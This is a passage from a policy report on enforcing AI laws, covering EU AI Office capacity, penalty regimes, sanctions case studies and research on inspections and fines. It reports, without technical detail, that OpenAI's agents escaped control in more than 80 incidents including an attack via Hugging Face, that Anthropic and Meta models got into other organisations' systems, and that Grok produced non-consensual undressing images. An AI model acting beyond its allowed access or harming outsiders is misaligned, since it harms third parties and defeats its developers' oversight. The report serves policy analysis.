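### Evaluators and national authorities

Stan reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. A Commission official gave broadly similar figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026): 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole Office.

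If a thorough evaluation takes six people four months, 36 people working on nothing else could complete 18 a year, enough to examine each leading developer at least once but not every model it releases. They also have to hold dialogues and read replies, and the amending regulation has given the Office many more products to supervise.

The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amending regulation requires adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget process. It also lets the Office recover its costs from operators of AI systems that break the rules, but this won't fund evaluations that find no violation.

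Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The Commission can appoint evaluators directly from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can also recruit other experts through an open call. The sign-up form for the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* includes a question about applicants' experience evaluating risks, which suggests that the Office is looking for more evaluators.

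Independence will be a problem for the Commission's outside experts, as it is for auditors. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The people who know the leading models best have often tested them for the companies that made them. The Commission may have to choose less experienced evaluators if it applies the rule strictly, but a looser approach may let in some who hope for future work from the developer they are examining.

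National authorities are another weak point. EU countries were supposed to appoint them by August 2025. When enforcement began a year later, the Commission was still saying that enforcement would depend on governments appointing these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

The Office can question a model developer on its own, but it may need local officials' help to enter a company's premises. National authorities also supervise most products that other firms build on a developer's model. If a customer-service tool in Portugal and a tutoring app in Poland failed because of the same fault in the model, the two national authorities would be well placed to notice. A country without a working authority would probably miss such a failure, and the Office might never hear of it.

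### Whether to start with dialogue

Dialogue has practical advantages for an office that knows less than the companies it supervises. An engineer can explain a confusing test log in an hour, and officials who were unsure what to ask can follow up immediately. WSGR sensibly advises companies to prepare for a formal request with legal review and accuracy checks, but these steps will probably make the replies slower and more guarded.

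Dialogue can also correct a problem quickly when the company is willing. The company in the example could restart the missing test within a week, whereas a contested case could last for years. Developers are also more likely to mention problems early if they trust the Office not to use every admission as evidence against them. The Office needs developers to volunteer information because it has so few staff.

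Still, a company can use friendly conversation to gain time. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and news of the Commission's formal questions about the incidents came 80 days later. The Office lacked formal powers for the first 12 of those days, but the rest of the delay is hard to excuse if the Office spent it waiting for voluntary disclosures that proved inadequate.

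Outsiders can't tell whether a private dialogue has fixed a dangerous fault. For AI systems, the Office must publish any decision that makes commitments binding or finds a breach, including the company's name. The procedural rules for models don't require this, so other developers might learn very little even from a successful case.

That matters for general deterrence, because other companies can respond only to enforcement they know about. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect. The early cases brought no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is one observer's reading, without a measured effect, but it fits deterrence theory.

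Several groups want the Office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter in July, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Office in another open letter to follow its information requests with the full range of measures, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results.

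American pressure makes the Office's caution harder to interpret. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. If the AI Office keeps talking to a developer, it may be getting good answers or avoiding a trade dispute. Other developers who suspect it is avoiding a dispute will lower their estimate of p, the chance of being caught and punished.

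Dialogue therefore makes most sense when a duty is unclear and the company is answering fully. It is a poor choice after a model has attacked outsiders, or when a company's voluntary answers leave important gaps. The Office could limit each dialogue to, say, 60 days, then formally request any missing information. It could also publish its questions and any changes the developer had made, leaving out trade secrets. Developers could still explain themselves informally, but they would gain less by delaying.

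## Sanctions used against AI companies so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had asked model developers many questions but had not fined any of them. Most sanctions against AI companies have come from older laws on road traffic, privacy, consumer protection and exports. The newer AI laws contain penalties, but some are small and others have not yet taken effect.

### What the laws allow

| Law | Maximum penalty | What makes it rise |
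|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority | The kind of breach and its seriousness |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | €15 million or 3% | Seriousness and duration |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity, up to the same cap |
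| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Severity and repetition |
| Texas AI law | $12,000 per curable violation; $200,000 per incurable one; $40,000 a day if a breach continues | Failure to fix the breach within 60 days of a notice |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No fines for at least a year from January 2026 |
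| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Officials rely on guidance and requests |

New York and Illinois have the clearest escalation, because the maximum penalty triples after a first violation (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The amounts are still small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum rises from 0.2% to 0.6% of a year's revenue.

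Texas escalates when a company fails to correct a breach. The state's attorney general must first send a notice, which starts a 60-day cure period. A company that fixes the breach in that time and confirms the fix in writing pays nothing. This is sensible for a missing document, but it would reward the invented company that skipped its biological weapons test. If SB 53 had a 60-day cure period, that company could release the model, wait for the state's letter, let the outside team finish its last five weeks of work, and owe nothing while keeping its whole head start.

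In the EU, the maximum fine depends on the type of breach. It is highest for banned practices, but the ceilings do not rise for a second offence. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. The fixed amount matters most to smaller developers, since one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. Sanctions escalate through the orders that can accompany a fine, such as an AI Office order to restrict or recall a model.

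South Korea can fine a company that ignores an order to correct a breach, but its system has few steps and a very low maximum penalty. The grace period gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also means there is no financial deterrent until at least January 2027. Japan has no fines, but its government can investigate, advise companies and ask them to cooperate. This may work for companies that depend on good relations with officials in Tokyo, but it is less likely to work for others.

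SB 53 does not provide for escalating sanctions. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), applies only to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a false statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains, but the clause contains no penalty for those that don't.

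The $1 million cap applies to each violation, but the clause does not define what counts as one violation. If a company skipped the same promised test on six releases, a court might count six violations, for a maximum of $6 million, or one continuing violation, for a maximum of $1 million.

### California's case against OpenAI

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The state's biggest AI case relies on much older law. It concerns the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

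The case moved fairly quickly. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

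On 1 June, before the attack, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint is about ChatGPT's dangers to its users and also names the chief executive, Sam Altman (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 3 August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation of the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

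The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI had also publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

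The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53, but that law could still matter because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies appear in its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53.

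The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under them, California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, and hand over any profits it made from the practices.

The fines are harder to predict because they depend on how a judge counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But a court could instead count misleading statements to customers, which could make the total much larger. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

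OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company had already announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring in its report of 26 August. These changes came before the subpoena, so the lawsuit cannot have caused them, but embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit or good sense could have.

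### Robotaxi permits

California's regulators have much more control over robotaxis than over AI models, because a company needs the Department of Motor Vehicles' permission to run robotaxis on public roads.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension.

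The financial penalties came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It paid another $500,000 that November to settle a criminal charge over a false report, and California's utilities commission had already collected $112,500. The total of about $2.1 million was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits, and the trust of the officials who could restore them, was far more serious. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

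The November 2026 action against Waymo, Google's sister company, was much narrower. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars kept entering construction zones even after the department had put corrective actions and restrictions in place. On 11 November the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers its commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

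This looks a lot like the enforcement pyramid. The regulator started with milder measures, and when those failed, it banned one risky activity and left the rest of the business alone. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Waymo can still drive on city streets, and the ban lasts only until it corrects the problems.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market that had them, although California's order applied only within the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the places affected. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway service in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The earlier pause evidently did not solve the underlying problem, which is a reason to wait before counting the new one as a success.

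It is also unclear whether the ban makes the roads safer overall. It will keep Waymo's cars out of freeway construction zones. But if the cars crash less often than human drivers on the rest of the freeway, people who switch to ordinary taxis could be slightly less safe.

### Italy's two kinds of order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has imposed both a temporary ban and a fine on the same companies, so its cases allow a rough comparison of the two sanctions.

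At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on such data, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy almost immediately. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most due by the end of that month. OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April.

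The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, took almost 21 months to fine OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then ChatGPT had gone through several generations of models, and the fine had little relevance to the product people were using.

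Replika, a chatbot that people use as a virtual friend or partner, received a similar order in February 2023 because it had no effective way to keep children out. In May 2025, the Garante fined its American developer, Luka, €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate more than two years after the first order. So a ban can make a company act quickly without fixing the problem properly, particularly if nobody checks the changes it makes.

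### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for identifying people. European authorities concluded it had no right to process images of people's faces without their consent.

France's data protection authority escalated its enforcement against Clearview in steps. In late 2021 it ordered the company to stop and gave it two months to comply. After receiving no adequate response, it fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022 and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 it added €5.2 million, equivalent to 52 days of delay. By then Italy and Greece had each fined the company €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

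Clearview has argued that European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was examining whether Clearview's directors could be held personally liable, since earlier fines had not changed the company's behavior. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 for the same reason. Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and they were still disputing jurisdiction three years later.

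Graduated sanctions are useless against a company that regulators cannot force to comply. France could add a daily penalty to a fine that Clearview was ignoring, but the larger amount put no more pressure on the company because nobody could collect it. Blocking the product would not have helped either, since Clearview says it sells nothing in the EU.

American law had more effect on Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups under Illinois's biometric data law, and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits of this kind.

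Clearview is an extreme case for frontier AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have European customers, offices and bank accounts, so they cannot ignore a fine as Clearview has. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and earns nothing in Europe is more like Clearview.

### Rite Aid's ban on facial recognition

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of their families or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy or train its staff to use it, and that false matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

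In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell outside companies that held the data to do the same. Rite Aid was not fined. It was in bankruptcy and might not have been able to pay.

A deletion order suits AI well because it removes part of the gain from the breach. The FTC used one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. If a developer spends $30 million training a model on data it had no right to use, a $10 million fine still lets it keep the model, while a deletion order takes the model away. These orders are difficult to enforce, however, because copies are easy to hide and the developer may already have used the model to help train another one.

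The order came too late to stop the harm, since Rite Aid said it had ended the programme more than three years earlier. The ban mostly prevented the company from restarting it. The order might have a larger effect on other retailers, because the FTC spelled out that it expects anyone using such a system to test it beforehand, check its accuracy regularly and notify customers. Nobody appears to have measured whether retailers have done so.

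### Blocking Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok often generated the edited images, which appeared publicly on X.

Several governments acted within days of one another, so it is hard to tell which of them had an effect. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January, X announced that Grok on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation that same week, and on 16 January he sent a letter demanding that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends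 Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia lifted its block with conditions on 1 February.

The first restriction came before any country had imposed a block, so bad publicity and the threat of action had already had some effect. But charging for the feature was a weak response because paying customers could still abuse it. The stronger promise followed the two blocks and investigations in other countries. The blocks probably helped, although Indonesia and Malaysia are not X's most valuable markets, and pressure from London, Brussels and California may have mattered more.

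Later in January, the European Commission started a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The EU also changed the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The change took 11 months, but a company that offers such a tool now risks the highest fine in the Act, 7% of turnover.

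### Anthropic's three weeks without its best models

The US Commerce Department took the fastest action against a frontier developer under export controls, not an AI safety law. These controls normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to other countries, but on 12 June 2026 the department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, gives these dates.

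The episode answered a question left open by the theory of deterrence: the American government can take a leading model off the market, and businesses that rely on it will cope for a few weeks, presumably by switching to a rival's model. This makes the threat of the harshest sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, more believable than it was. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its initial release of another model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and it had an obvious reason to, since its main competitor had just lost two products.

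But the withdrawal probably should not count as punishment. An executive order that month had asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their top models, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. No court or agency had found that Anthropic had broken a safety rule. Because no breach was stated, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected anything before the models came back.

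### Market access against fines

| Case | Time before the main measure | Money | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, permits suspended | 22 days after the crash | About $2.1 million, mostly a year later | Stopped driverless service nationwide |
| Waymo, freeway ban | After earlier corrective steps had failed | None | Paused freeway rides in other states too |
| OpenAI in Italy | Offline almost at once; fined after nearly 21 months | €15 million fine, annulled | New notices, objection form and age question within a month |
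| Replika in Italy | Ordered to stop in February 2023; fined after 27 months | €5 million fine | Age checks still inadequate in 2025 |
| Clearview in Europe | About 11 months from French order to fine | €95.7 million in EU fines, which noyb says it ignored | None visible |
| Rite Aid, ban and deletion | More than three years after use ended | None | Had already stopped |
| Grok, blocked in Asia | Days | None from the blocks | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
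| Anthropic, models withdrawn | Immediate | None | Withdrew the models; anything else is unknown |
| OpenAI in California | Sued 118 days after disclosure | None yet | Announced safer testing before the suit |

Companies moved faster when a government controlled their access to customers. Cruise, Waymo, OpenAI in Italy and Anthropic all changed what they were selling within days or weeks. No fine in the table produced a visible change that quickly, and the largest set of fines had no visible effect.

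This is partly because a temporary withdrawal can cost a company more than a fine. Suppose a model earns its developer $2 million a day in one country. Three weeks off the market would cost the developer $42 million, with losses starting immediately. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, a $15 million fine due in 21 months is equivalent to paying about $12.7 million today. An even chance that a court will annul the fine reduces its expected cost to about $6.3 million. The withdrawal is then more than six times as expensive, although the fine may look more severe in a headline.

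Taking away a company's permit also gives it a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly by producing evidence and proposing fixes. Cruise, for example, had to convince the motor vehicle department before it could drive again. A company appealing against a fine usually gains from delay, because it can keep selling in the meantime. OpenAI can likewise keep selling ChatGPT while it argues with Bonta about subpoenas.

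These cases don't support much stronger conclusions than that. The nine cases come from about seven legal systems, range from robotaxis to a pharmacy, and have no comparison groups. Regulators also save bans for emergencies, when a company is already under intense pressure from customers, reporters and its own staff, so the emergency accounts for some of the speed with which bans worked. A fine imposed in the same week, if any law allowed it, might have worked faster than the fines in the table did.

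Most of the companies' quick responses were simply what the sanctions required. A company that withdraws a model on government orders has obeyed, but it has not necessarily become safer. The better test is what it does once it gets its customers back. By that test, Replika did poorly and Waymo's earlier pause was evidently not enough. OpenAI made real but modest changes in Italy, adding a notice and an age question but leaving its models much as they were.

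These cases also provide little evidence about general deterrence, the effect of sanctions on companies that were not themselves sanctioned. Waymo knew what had happened to Cruise and still had repeated trouble in construction zones. It may have been far more careful than it would otherwise have been, or it may have learned to be candid with regulators, since Cruise's worst mistake was concealment. Finding out would require information from inside the company.

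### When a company cannot tell what it did wrong

Quick sanctions are more likely to be wrong, because the authority acts before it has all the evidence. They can also be arbitrary if nobody has written down what triggers them.

California's order against Waymo does reasonably well here. The company knew it needed a permit, the department named the hazard and the incidents, and the obvious way to get the order lifted is to show that the cars no longer drive into construction zones. Italy's first order against OpenAI was more abrupt, since the Garante acted before hearing the company's side, but OpenAI had a written list of conditions within two weeks. Publishing such a list is probably the easiest way to protect against abuse, because outsiders can check whether the authority keeps its word when the company complies.

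The action against Anthropic had no such public list. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. There may be good reasons to keep some of it secret, especially if a model can find weaknesses in important software. But without describing any weaknesses, a government could still publish what kind of test it uses, what type of result leads to a withdrawal, and how a company can challenge the decision.

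Vague criteria also weaken deterrence, even when the sanction is severe. A company deciding whether to run a safety test cares how much the test lowers its chance of punishment. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost it $400 million, and the chance of one is 10% if it skips the test and 2% if it runs it. Running the test then saves the company an expected $32 million. If the chance is 10% either way, because the decision depends on politics or on rules the company has never seen, the test saves it nothing, and it would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

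OpenAI says California singled it out. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems, and California has not sued either of them over those incidents. The state has fair reasons for treating OpenAI differently, since OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack and the state says the company obstructed its inquiry. But the figure of 80 incidents partly reflects how hard OpenAI looked and what it told the state. If other developers mainly learn that a long list of incidents ends up in a legal complaint, they may search their logs less thoroughly.

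The lawsuit is slower than the export-control action and rests on a nuisance law with no provisions on AI, but it has the clear advantage that California must state its accusations in public and prove them to a judge, and OpenAI can answer. Whichever side wins, other developers should learn something about how carefully they have to contain a model during testing. SB 53 could make this equally clear at less expense if the legislature added a duty to contain models during testing and let a court order a developer to suspend unsafe tests.

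## What inspections and fines have achieved in other industries

The AI cases lack comparison groups, but regulators of factories and paper mills oversee hundreds or thousands of similar sites. They sometimes choose sites to inspect at random, or publicise only fines above a certain amount. Researchers can then compare sites that are largely similar except in how the regulator treated them.

### Inspections chosen at random

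California's safety inspectors randomly choose some of the workplaces they inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

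If the uninspected firms had 100 injuries costing $1 million in total, the inspected firms would have had 91 costing $740,000, or about 19% less per injury. The lower average is reassuring because firms that responded to an inspection by discouraging workers from reporting injuries would probably have suppressed minor claims first, which would have raised the average. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fear of a fine and how much from an expert pointing out hazards such as an unguarded saw. But it measures how many people were hurt, which most of the evidence on AI rules does not.

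Random inspections did much less in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial with Gujarat's pollution regulator at 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants, and the regulator assigned the extra visits at random. According to Duflo and colleagues' 2014 draft, these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution limits. Their compliance improved only slightly.

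The likely reason is that the extra visits were random and mostly reached plants that the regulator had decided to leave alone. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten visits. The draft also found that serious costs fell mainly on extreme polluters, so a moderate polluter could receive a citation and continue as before. In a simulation based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They still judged the regulator's information about the plants to be poor, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The separate trial of auditors in Gujarat supports that conclusion, because more accurate readings there led to lower pollution.

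The Californian and Indian results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. The California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. The Gujarat trial added random visits to a system that already concentrated on the worst plants, so it measured only the effect of the additional visits. Penalties probably mattered too, since a plant has little reason to change if inspections rarely lead to them.

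### How far one penalty reaches

An inspection or a fine can also affect firms that never receive one. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied this effect, known as general deterrence, at 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to file monthly reports of their discharges into rivers. Over the period they reported 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines, roughly one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000.

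The researchers tested whether mills broke their limits less often after the authority in their state had fined any mill there. They controlled for inspections, each mill's past emissions and lasting differences between mills. The chance of a violation fell by about 64% throughout the state in the year after a fine, and was still about 27% lower in the following year. A state with ten mills, each with a 2% chance of a violation in any month, would normally average 2.4 violations a year. After a fine, it would average about 0.9 in the first year and 1.8 in the second.

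The fined mill reacted only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Shimshack and Ward think the fine changed what every mill believed about the regulator. In Becker's model, this means each mill raised its estimate of p, the chance of punishment. This partly explains the Harrington paradox, because a regulator that seldom fines anyone can still keep most firms compliant if they watch each other's cases.

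Whether a fine was imposed mattered much more than its size. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. Formal orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect, but there were only 44 of them, so the researchers could have missed a modest one.

The study was observational. Authorities tend to fine mills after a period of poor compliance, and some of those mills would have improved anyway. Controlling for past emissions should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all. The mills also reported their own violations, so a fine might have frightened them into lying. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported compliance changed when an inspector was present and found no sign that it did. Employees had a personal reason to be honest, because they risked prison for falsifying a report.

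Mills in the same state apparently learned of each other's fines without a publicity campaign. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violators to make sure that employers heard about the fines. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications if the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

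OSHA issued press releases only for fines above a threshold of about $40,000, which created a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the threshold to isolate the effect of publicity. After a press release, other workplaces substantially improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much, which is about two years of work for an inspector who does two a week.

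The figure is so large partly because a press release reaches many employers at once, while an inspector visits one. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who might demand higher pay or leave if they learned that their workplace was dangerous. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he warned that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, and suggested that social media could replace some of it.

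### Harsher treatment for repeat violators

The closest test of graduated sanctions comes from the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency labels the worst offenders "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix their problems. Blundell and colleagues describe in a 2019 draft how this worked at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, a pipeline leaked benzene, and the refinery received the label. When it had another minor release in 2012, its fine was twice as large as before. The scrutiny continued until the refinery had invested twice in pollution control, and in 2013 the refinery returned to normal treatment.

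Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this system achieves. They built a model of a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, because they could not switch the system off at only some plants and compare the results. The plant weighs the cost of investing against the fines, inspections and labels it expects if it waits. They estimated those costs from seven years of records, with more than 2.3 million observations, and then changed the rules in the model.

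They first gave every violator the same fine for the same conduct, whatever its record, and kept total fines unchanged. Pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep damage at its original level without escalating fines, the regulator would have had to raise total fines by 519%, for example from $10 million a year to about $62 million.

Escalation works well in the model because it spares plants that fix a problem promptly and puts pressure on those that don't. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which plants can clean up cheaply, because their behaviour reveals it. A steeper increase than the actual one added very little, according to the draft.

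These results are simulated and assume that plants look ahead and calculate sensibly. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory test of a similar scheme, people responded less sharply than theory predicted, so the true benefit may be smaller. Escalation would still be worthwhile unless the benefit were much smaller.

In later work on water pollution, Shimshack and Ward found that an additional sanction deterred far more violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom offend. This seems to conflict with the finding of Blundell and colleagues, but they compared escalation with no escalation, while Shimshack and Ward asked where to use one more sanction. A regulator could act on both results by treating repeat offenders more harshly while still making sure that a first offence brings some penalty.

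### Fines under Europe's privacy law

Frontier developers resemble Google and Meta more than paper mills, so the most relevant evidence should come from fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. This evidence is weak. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that research on the fines has mostly compared their size between countries or tried to predict it. In *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), the economist Garrett Johnson explains that more ambitious studies are difficult because the law affected so many firms that a good comparison group is hard to find, and because both compliance and enforcement varied.

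The best available study is of cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website store small files used to track them. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived versions of 11,364 websites from 30 countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a button to reject all tracking rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Compliance was higher where regulators had given more guidance and taken more action.

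In December 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google and Meta because people could accept tracking with one click but could not refuse it as easily. After the fine, Google changed its consent banner throughout the EU, although the CNIL had power only in France.

The evidence on other firms is only correlational. Guidance and fines often came at the same time, and countries with active regulators may have more privacy-conscious customers. Toubiana works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the result. The software found only about half of the banners that people found by hand, though this should affect the estimated trend less than the estimated level.

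Dimova and colleagues also found that the companies that supply ready-made banners to thousands of websites hardly responded to enforcement. One popular supplier's banners had a reject button on 55% of pages and another's on 13%. Most of the improvement came from website owners who chose to add the button. A single change by a supplier could have corrected thousands of sites, so the regulators may have pressured the wrong companies. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it sanctions only the firms that build products on a faulty model.

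Studies of the GDPR's overall effect don't settle whether fines work. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared publishers that had to follow the law with publishers that didn't, and estimated that it reduced the number of trackers by about 15%. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found that tracking on European news sites fell at first but bounced back within months. Both studies measured the effect of having the law, not of punishing anyone under it. Laws without enforcement may achieve little, though. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a comparison of ten jurisdictions. In that comparison, Brazil, India and South Africa require consent before tracking, much as the EU does, but their tracking levels are closer to those of places without that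 requirement.

Many of the fines have also cost companies very little so far. Ireland, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, has fined them more than €4 billion but had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%, when Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* appeared. Companies have successfully appealed against fines in most jurisdictions, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026). Ireland may still collect some of the rest, but a company deciding today whether to break the law will discount such fines heavily.

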